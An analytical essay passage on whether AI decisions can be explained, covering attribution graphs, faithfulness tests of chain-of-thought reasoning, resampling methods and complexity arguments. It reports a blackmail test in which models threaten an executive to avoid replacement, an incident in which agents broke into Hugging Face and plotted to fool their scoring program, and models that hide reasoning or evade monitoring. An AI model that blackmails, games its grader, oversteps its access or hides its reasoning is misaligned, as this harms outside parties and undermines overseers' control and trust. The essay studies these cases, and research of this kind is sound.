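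Kästner and Crook recommend mechanistic interpretability as a remedy, which studies networks with methods borrowed from biology. In their view, a mechanistic explanation describes how the organised activities of a system's parts produce its behaviour. Researchers divide the behaviour into smaller functions, find the parts that carry them out, and check their account with several kinds of evidence. They may also rebuild the mechanism. Chris Olah and colleagues did this with a network that recognises images, tracing how early units that respond to edges feed later ones that respond to lines and then curves. The mechanism involved about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences were enough to describe what they did. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow that description, and it responded to images much as the original did.

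Attribution graphs fall between the two approaches because they describe parts and their activities, but for one input at a time. They also meet a standard that philosophers apply to mechanisms in the brain. Carl Craver proposed in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that something is a working part of a mechanism if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed Haiku's answer, and asking about Oakland instead of Dallas activated the California features. These results show only that the features were parts of the mechanism behind these answers. In Glennan's terms, the whole arrangement may be an ephemeral mechanism that never recurs.

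Kästner and Crook are right that a collection of such graphs is not a general account. But their claim that no number of local explanations could reveal the system's organisation seems too strong if it extends to graphs, because the same features can appear in many graphs, and researchers can test whether they play the same role each time. The addition features are an example. Kästner and Crook also accept that methods for explaining single outputs can help researchers look for mechanisms.

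Conversely, understanding a mechanism in general may not explain a single answer. CLIP's mistake was easy to explain from general knowledge because one mechanism dominated it. Olah's account of curve detection wouldn't explain why the network mistook a particular dog for a cat unless someone also found out how the curve detectors responded to that photograph.

### Later work

Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making attribution graphs, and Anthropic released it. Researchers elsewhere can use it to compute graphs for models that already have trained features, and test the graphs by changing those features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated and extended the work with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. This makes it less likely that the method depends on one company's models or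 code, although the group included people who had invented the method.

Other researchers have looked for patterns across whole models. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used a million tokens of text to map which features are active together in two small open models. Such a map may show how features are organised. But features can be active together without affecting each other, and the map doesn't explain any single answer.

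In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a different way of reading a model's internal state. Their Jacobian lens identifies words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. If h is the internal state at some layer and h_final is the state from which the model calculates its next token, the lens uses the average

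J = E[∂h_final/∂h],

which measures how a small change in h would affect h_final at the same or a later token. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the same calculation on a single prompt would mix the general tendency to produce a word with the way the model happens to be using the concept in that context. An attribution graph keeps the details of one prompt, whereas the lens deliberately averages them away to get a reading with the same meaning everywhere.

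The lens often shows intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it showed "spider". When the researchers replaced the spider component of the internal state with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar tests on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These tests were more systematic than the selected cases of 2025 and used newer models. The swap may have failed in the remaining trials because the answer also depended on something the lens doesn't capture. The basic lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and the components it identifies never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the internal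 state. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

A word can appear in the lens without causing the output. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether they asked the model to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When they replaced the component for Spanish with the one for French, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

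## Does a model's written reasoning explain what it did?

Researchers need access to a model's weights to draw an attribution graph, but anyone can read a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that developers have trained many language models to write before an answer or action. A bank whose model refused a loan could look up this reasoning and find, for example, the sentence "The applicant's debts are high for her income." However, the model might have written the same sentence about an applicant it refused for some other reason.

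### Reasoning that the answer depends on

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so to multiply two long numbers it usually has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. The answer then depends on the chain of thought, and changing a digit halfway through will usually change the result. On an easy question, the model may be able to find the answer without writing anything first, so the reasoning it writes may not be what produced the answer.

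In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' chains of thought short or added mistakes to them to test whether the answers depended on the reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the models could still reach the correct answer. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

Written reasoning that determines a model's answer may still omit an important influence on that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning the model used. If an applicant's name made a model search her finances more closely for problems, the model might refuse her because of the problems it wrote about, without mentioning her name. Editing the chain of thought would show that the refusal depended on those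 problems, but only changing the name would show that the name had influenced the decision.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

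Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. In 10,276 runs, a hint given in words changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models. A second method searched the reasoning for phrases that referred to the hint, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three other models judged the remaining cases.

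| What the hint claimed | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

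The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion because the methods measure different things. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the opinion, but Claude often judged that the argument did not rely on it. Young did not check either method against human judgements. With Claude as judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen's group had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard or an updated model could explain the difference. These percentages therefore depend on how they are measured as well as on the model.

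Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some of the answers may have changed by chance. The hint about an earlier conversation changed the answer to the hinted one in only 11% of runs. Suppose that 9% of answers would have changed on a second run without a hint, and that a third of those changes landed on the hinted answer. Chance would then account for 3 of the 11 percentage points. In those cases, the experiment would count reasoning that didn't mention the hint as unfaithful, even though it left nothing out.

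The final answer is usually a worse guide to what the model did than the chain of thought is. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. A user who sees only the answer and its stated justification would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements of the hint.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for inconsistencies in how models answer ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then answer yes again when asked whether it is shorter, giving a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely faithful.

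People also misreport their reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer a plausible reason from general beliefs about what influences choices. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so its stated reasons can affect the result. In both cases, though, someone has to compare many choices to detect the hidden influence.

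### How resampling works

To find out which parts of a chain of thought affected the outcome, researchers can resample it, which means running the model many times from one point in its text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, test a sentence S in this way:

1. They cut the chain of thought just before S and let the model continue 100 times. The continuations have various sentences in place of S and may reach different answers.
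2. They discard the continuations that begin with a sentence that means much the same as S.
3. They put S back and let the model continue from there 100 times.
4. They compare how often each answer follows with S and without it.

If p(a) is the share of continuations without S that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share with S, the effect of the sentence is

D = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)],

where the sum runs over all the answers. D is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. If the model gives one answer in 80% of runs with S and another in 20%, but splits evenly between them without S, D is about 0.22. Chance also causes differences. With two evenly split answers and 100 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so small effects show up only as averages over many sentences.

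Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a model with 14 billion weights. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect solution to each. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has three digits, and each of the other four 6s takes four digits. The model was at first heading for 20, the result of counting four digits for every 6. Its chance of reaching 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of success rose sharply. Researchers would have missed this effect if they had made the model answer immediately after sentence 13, because it had not yet done the calculation.

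Across the 20 solutions, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect on average than sentences in which it did calculations. Once the model has decided on a calculation, it will probably carry it out even if someone removes one of the steps. The model needed the arithmetic to reach 19, but its decision to convert the number better explains why it reached 19 rather than 20.

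A model may also repeat a removed idea later in different words. The answer then stays the same, much as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample each time the idea comes back, until they have runs in which it never appears. They then compare the outcomes with those of runs that contain the original sentence.

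### Stated motives for blackmail

Macar and colleagues used this method on a test that Anthropic researchers had published. In the test, a model working as a company's email assistant reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped and replaced. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him, and its reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader would naturally conclude that the model blackmailed him to save itself.

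Macar and colleagues took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Statements about self-preservation usually stayed out of the reasoning after only one to four resamples, and their absence hardly changed what the model did. The average effect was between 0.001 and 0.003, which for two equally likely outcomes is a shift of about two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The researchers suggest that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations than to causes.

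The researchers call this a null finding, and self-preservation may still have played a part. Every run started from the same emails about the planned replacement, so they had removed the model's statement of the motive but not the threat that may have produced it. To test whether the threat mattered, they would have to remove it from the emails and count how often the model still chose blackmail.

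The same paper examines how a hint can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning. The researchers found 40 questions on which a hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

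This is evidence against the view that the model adopts the hinted answer and then invents an argument for it. The hint seems to have biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The answer did depend on the written reasoning, but the reasoning left out the hint's influence and may not have contained any single false statement.

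### One transcript is one draw

This matters for individual decisions such as hiring. Macar and colleagues asked a model with 8 billion weights whether to interview applicants for a computing job. They used eight CVs on which its answers varied, and changed only the name, to suggest a man or a woman, Black or white. On average, the model recommended an interview 46% of the time. Calling the applicant overqualified was one of the statements that made it more likely to refuse.

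The name influenced which statements the model wrote. The researchers estimated that about 78% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men came through these statements, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. An applicant who read her own transcript might correctly identify the sentence containing "overqualified" as the point where the decision turned against her, but she could not tell from the transcript whether her name had made the model more likely to write it.

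A transcript is one sample from the many chains of thought the model could have written for the same prompt. The claim "The model rejected her because she was overqualified" implies that it would have rejected her less often if it had not treated her as overqualified. Evidence for this has to come from comparing many runs, even though the claim is about one decision.

### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

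In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (language models that carry out long tasks by running commands) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents did this to steal solutions to the exercises.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they reached a different conclusion about the agents' main motive. They found that most of the agents seemed to be looking for information about the program that scored their work, so that they could trick it.

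The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many had several motives, and the classifier judged the main one to be the scoring program for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

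The agents' earlier work supports the same conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, and before the attack began, they had found a way to produce the codes that the exercises required. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes. Stealing codes would not have helped them pass such a check, and much of their joint work before the attack had been on ways to fool the program. Many of the exercises were also impossible to complete as instructed, which helps explain why the agents looked for ways to cheat.

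Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary. They did not have time to check the classifications closely, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to separate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation and often adopted the point of view of the agents it read about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

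They also could not resample the decisions of the unreleased model behind the other 95%, because they could not run it. Of the 100 agents, 97 expressed an interest in the scoring program, but this does not show how many would have stayed out without it. The agents were also not 100 independent runs, because they read one another's messages, much as listeners in one of Salganik's music worlds saw the same download counts. Their agreement therefore does not show how often such an attack would happen if OpenAI repeated the test.

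Individual decisions are harder to explain than the group's aim. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Recognising that the attack was wrong doesn't explain why the first agent refused, since others recognised it too and joined.

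Future investigators may find less evidence in a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitoring, though mostly in tests that instructed it to do so.

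## Are large networks too complex for short explanations?

Attribution graphs, resampling and other methods for explaining a model's answers leave gaps. Better tools might close these gaps, but several writers argue that no tool can, because a large network is too complex for any explanation a person could follow. Their reasons include the size of the networks, theorems about description length, computational irreducibility and the failure of earlier rule-based AI programs. Most of these arguments concern explaining everything a network does, and someone who asks about a single decision may need much less.

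### A terabyte and a paragraph

The weights of the most advanced models fill terabytes. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think it unlikely that anyone could reduce such a model's behaviour to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If this billionfold reduction were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They also think that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule gets right. A short explanation would leave out these cases, where the danger often lies.

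In a 2018 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed a network that decides whether a picture contains a pedestrian. People may ask why it made a particular decision, but Hinton said that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, the problem would have been solved long ago. Even if no simple rules work for every picture, the decision about one picture may have a short explanation. For example, the network may have recognised the pedestrian by a pair of legs, and painting over the legs would test that.

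The size of a file is also a poor measure of how much there is to explain. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so anyone with the training code, the random seed and exactly repeatable arithmetic could in principle reproduce its weights. Their description length is therefore no greater than that of a fairly ordinary program. A language model's description would also have to include its training data, which may take up more space than the weights. But AlphaZero's training code doesn't explain why it sacrificed a queen. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but not obviously easier to understand.

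*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) applies the argument from size to single decisions. It imagines a network that uses 100 facts about a loan applicant. Listing all the facts and weights would be useless to her, but naming only the top one or two would be inaccurate, because the others also contributed.

The short answer's accuracy depends on how large the contributions are. Suppose a model adds up 100 contributions and approves the loan if the total is above 0. If the applicant's debts contribute −5 and every other fact contributes between −0.02 and 0.02, the others can add at most 1.98, so her debts guarantee a refusal. "Your debts are too high" is then short and correct. Now suppose 48 facts contribute 0.1 each and 52 contribute −0.1 each. The total is −0.4, and reversing any three of the negative contributions would have got her the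 loan. There are 22,100 groups of three, so picking one would be as arbitrary as picking one group of eight voters to explain candidate A's election win.

Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that many human choices have too many small causes for the person to explain. For example, a driver often can't say why they took one parking space rather than the next. Some of a network's decisions are probably like this too, but we can't tell which ones from its size.

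Yampolskiy also relies on the fact that some strings of data have no shorter description, but the reasons for a particular loan refusal may have one.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the argument from size into a theorem. Let f be the model, treated as a function from inputs to outputs, and let g be a simpler function that someone offers as an explanation of it. K(f) is the description length of f, which here means the length of the shortest program that gives the model's output for every input. The theorem states that if

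K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c depends only on the choice of computer, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g). But we assumed K(g) was smaller than K(f), so g must disagree with f on at least one input.

The theorem guarantees only one disagreement and does not show where it is. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone whose income exceeds their debts and rejects everyone else, except that it does the opposite for one application, whose number has 1,000 random digits. A complete description of the model has to include that number, which takes about 3,300 bits, so the simple rule is much shorter than the complete description. Yet the rule is right about every other application. Hendrycks and Hiscott are correct that a much shorter explanation must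 miss something, but whether it misses anything dangerous has to be checked case by case.

The theorem doesn't rule out a short description of a single decision. If the model refused an applicant, a function that refuses everyone matches that output, and few descriptions could be shorter. But that function is worthless as an explanation, because it would match any refusal, whatever the reason. A useful explanation must also be right about similar cases, such as the same application with a higher income, and its length depends on how many of these cases it must cover.

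Rao calculates how far from a given input a constant function stays accurate. If the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, the output at one point is accurate to within δ for every input within δ/L of that point. For example, if a credit score changes by at most 0.01 for every €1,000 of income, an applicant who scores 0.60 would score between 0.58 and 0.62 if their income were up to €2,000 higher or lower.

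For wider ranges, Rao claims that the explanation's length grows only with the logarithm of the range. He reasons that a short program can work out which small region an input falls in and return the right value for that region. But with ten inputs and a range ten times as wide, there are on the order of 10¹⁰ regions, and a program that stores all their values will be enormous unless the values follow a pattern.

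An applicant seldom needs to know about all these regions. If she asks only about her income, with everything else unchanged, one number may be enough. For example, the model may refuse her below €45,000 and accept her above it. The bank can check this for incomes up to €100,000, in steps of €100, by running the model about 1,000 times. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats all possible applicants has a much harder task, and the growth in the number of regions does matter for that.

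### A theorem about single outputs

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that does apply to single outputs. Suppose a model gives output y for input x with probability Q(y | x). They call an explanation e of the model's behaviour on that input completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output. They show that

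−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits that a character takes, C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that is the same for all models, inputs and outputs.

The explanation gives the probabilities, and a standard code based on them can specify y with about −log₂ Q(y | x) more bits. The explanation and those bits together form a program for y, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest program for y.

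Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a certain prompt, so that the first term is 0, and the shortest program for that answer has 5,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, and ignoring c, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 711 characters, or about a paragraph. If the answer is yes or no, C is tiny and the theorem sets almost no minimum length.

An explanation can even be completely faithful in this sense if it just quotes the answer and adds that the model always gives it, which would not help anyone who wanted to know why. Suzuki and Wang note that their result also covers a model's internal steps if we count them as part of the output. The output then includes billions of numbers, and a completely faithful account of them would probably be far too long to read.

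They conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This is sensible, and people already accept it elsewhere. Nobody expects a fire investigator to account for every flame, for example. They admit that nobody can calculate how complex a real task is. Their view that no short program can write good text is a hypothesis based on the long failure to produce one.

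### Does training find irreducible processes?

Description length does not measure how long a program runs, so neither theorem shows whether a network's behaviour has a shortcut. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), argues that it usually has none. He trained systems small enough to draw. In one of them, each cell of a grid followed one of two cellular-automaton rules, and the goal was a pattern that grew from a single black cell and lasted exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly switched the rule at one random place and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It easily reached the goal, but different runs found different solutions, and most had no recognisable mechanism.

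Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated, typically irreducible processes that "happen" to do what is wanted. He compares the result to a wall made from stones that were lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He also sees a trade-off, because a system must be computationally reducible for us to understand it, but then it can't use the full power of computation.

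His evidence for irreducibility is mostly that the solutions look complicated, which is an unreliable sign, as the prime numbers show. His grid example also counts against the trade-off, because he could build a simple solution by putting a single cell of the second rule in the right place. The task did not require an incomprehensible solution, although the search normally missed the simple one. Harder tasks may have no simple solution, but the example doesn't show this.

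The grid was also trained on only one starting row, so nothing in its training favoured a solution that would work for other rows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks do well on new inputs to the extent that they have learned regularities in their data, which gives researchers something to find. Wolfram also trained other small systems on many examples and saw no clear mechanism in them either. But researchers have found recognisable mechanisms in much larger networks, including the curve detectors that Olah's group rebuilt by hand. Wolfram allows for "pockets" of reducibility inside irreducible processes, but leaves open whether they cover the things people want to know.

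It is also unclear what irreducibility would mean for a single token. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition concerns how the amount of computation grows with the number of steps, but a network has a fixed number of layers. If a model uses 70 billion weights for each token, producing one takes roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions, plus some computation that depends on the length of the text. This total is known in advance, and the calculation always finishes. We can still ask whether a smaller calculation would give the same token. It often might, since Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models largely keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers.

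Long answers are closer to the processes Wolfram has in mind, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. He suggests that a very simple language model running on its own output resembles a tag system. A tag system repeatedly removes a block of symbols from the start of a sequence and uses it to determine which block to add at the end. Some tag systems are universal computers, so the limits on predicting Rule 110 apply to those too.

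A model that reasons for 50,000 tokens may likewise have no shortcut to its conclusion. Nobody has proved this for a real model, and some answers become predictable early. Bogdan's group found a case in which a single planning sentence made the right answer much more likely. The lack of a shortcut mainly makes an answer harder to predict. Once the model has answered, investigators have the whole text and can rerun the model from any point in it.

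### Systems that nobody designed

In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Ball (2024) combines Wolfram's argument with Hayek's idea of spontaneous order, an organised system that arises without anyone planning it. Hayek's main example was the market. Developers choose a network's design and training data, but nobody decides what each weight should do. Ball thinks such orders are almost always hard to understand, and he expects that some of what a network contains will have no rational explanation. He still thinks engineers will make models fairly or even very predictable, though perhaps never perfectly so.

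The lack of a designer is weak evidence by itself that large networks are too complex for short explanations. Nobody designed the heart, yet physiologists can explain how it pumps blood. Hayek doubted price forecasts because nobody can collect all the facts. As Ball recognises, that reason doesn't apply to networks, because researchers can measure everything inside them exactly. In Scheall's terms, researchers have a theory problem rather than a data problem, and a better theory might solve it.

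A related argument is that large models resemble ecosystems, which the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues described in 2011 as often computationally irreducible. If an advanced AI system and its surroundings are also irreducible, running the system in new circumstances is a more efficient way to find out what it will do there than studying its internal parts. The Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain that fell far short of its goal, seems to support the comparison. But critics also blamed the project's management, and neuroscientists, unlike AI researchers, can't read every connection in the network they study or repeat an experiment on it exactly.

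The best reply to this argument is that a coarse fact about a system may be easy to find even if its exact behaviour is hard to predict. We can't predict AlphaZero's moves without running it or doing similar work. But if we know that it searches ahead and favours positions in which it is winning, we can predict that it will beat an amateur. Similarly, a researcher might find the part of a model that detects safety tests, and learn from it that the model behaves differently outside them, without predicting any of its sentences. Researchers can't be sure of making such a discovery, but irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

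Coarse facts explain coarse features of a single case, as with Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata. AlphaZero's general method explains why it won a game, but not why it moved its bishop on move 20. The worry about new circumstances hardly applies when explaining a past decision, because the input is already recorded.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a stronger claim than Wolfram or Rao. His argument is a proof by contradiction:

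1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes what it does with every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules.
4. Experience has shown that expert systems are much weaker than language models.
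5. So no such set of rules can exist, and whatever a language model can do beyond an expert system must be unexplainable.

The mistake is in steps 3 and 4. History shows that the rules engineers wrote by hand were weak, not that every possible set of rules is. Yampolskiy observes that one could in principle convert any neural network into a huge decision tree made only of "if" statements. Each statement would be readable, and the tree would do everything the network does. No one could understand the whole tree because it would be too long, which brings us back to the argument from size.

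Cheng's second argument is that a master's skill involves many continuously changing quantities that all depend on one another, while language and rules are discrete. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose every cut depends on the blade, the joint, the angle of his wrist and much else. But equations often describe such relationships. For example, astronomers can calculate where the planets will be even though the planets continuously pull on one another. Digital networks are also less continuous than Cheng suggests, because computers store their weights with limited precision. Wolfram found that a small network still worked when he restricted its weights to discrete levels.

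He also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model could not explain itself. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem doesn't prevent a system from describing itself, and programmers can easily write a program that prints its own complete code.

Even if the first argument worked, it would not show that a network's valuable behaviour is the same as its unexplainable behaviour. Some unexplained behaviour has no value. Jordan's networks disagreed about hundreds of photographs but differed little in accuracy, so their particular mistakes were not what made them good. The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers is valuable, and it has been partly explained. Even Cheng accepts that partial explanations of a model's causes are useful for science and safety.

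### Looking for problems instead of a full account

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for more research into how models work internally. He wants a test like a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive. He expected it within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In one experiment, researchers deliberately gave a model a flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

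The argument from size largely doesn't apply to this goal, just as a doctor can find a tumour without explaining everything else about the patient. Rare cases are still a problem. Amodei reports that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, they had found at most about 3%. Ball quotes Olah's concern that existing methods may be unable to find the rarest features, which may be the ones that matter in unusual cases.

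Hendrycks and Hiscott are much less hopeful about the search for detailed mechanisms. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months identifying the parts involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained the model's behaviour less well. In 2025 Google DeepMind gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into features, after the tool did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests. These results are a good reason to doubt forecasts of rapid success, but they don't prove that finding detailed mechanisms is impossible.

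Hendrycks and Hiscott propose studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. They report that researchers have used such patterns to make models more honest and harder to manipulate. They also think Amodei's comparison with a scan supports their approach, because brain scans show which areas are active without tracing individual neurons. For a single answer, a broad pattern might show that the model treated a statement as false while asserting it, which would be a short but important explanation. But these patterns leave out detail, so they could miss unusual cases, just as a paragraph could.

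Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the search for detailed mechanisms can succeed only if people can understand what networks learn when they learn to handle new cases. They call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism and present it as a conjecture. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) discusses a weaker version, also a conjecture, that people can understand most of a model's important behaviour. Even if the weaker version is true, a particular decision that someone wants to challenge may be part of the behaviour that people can't understand.
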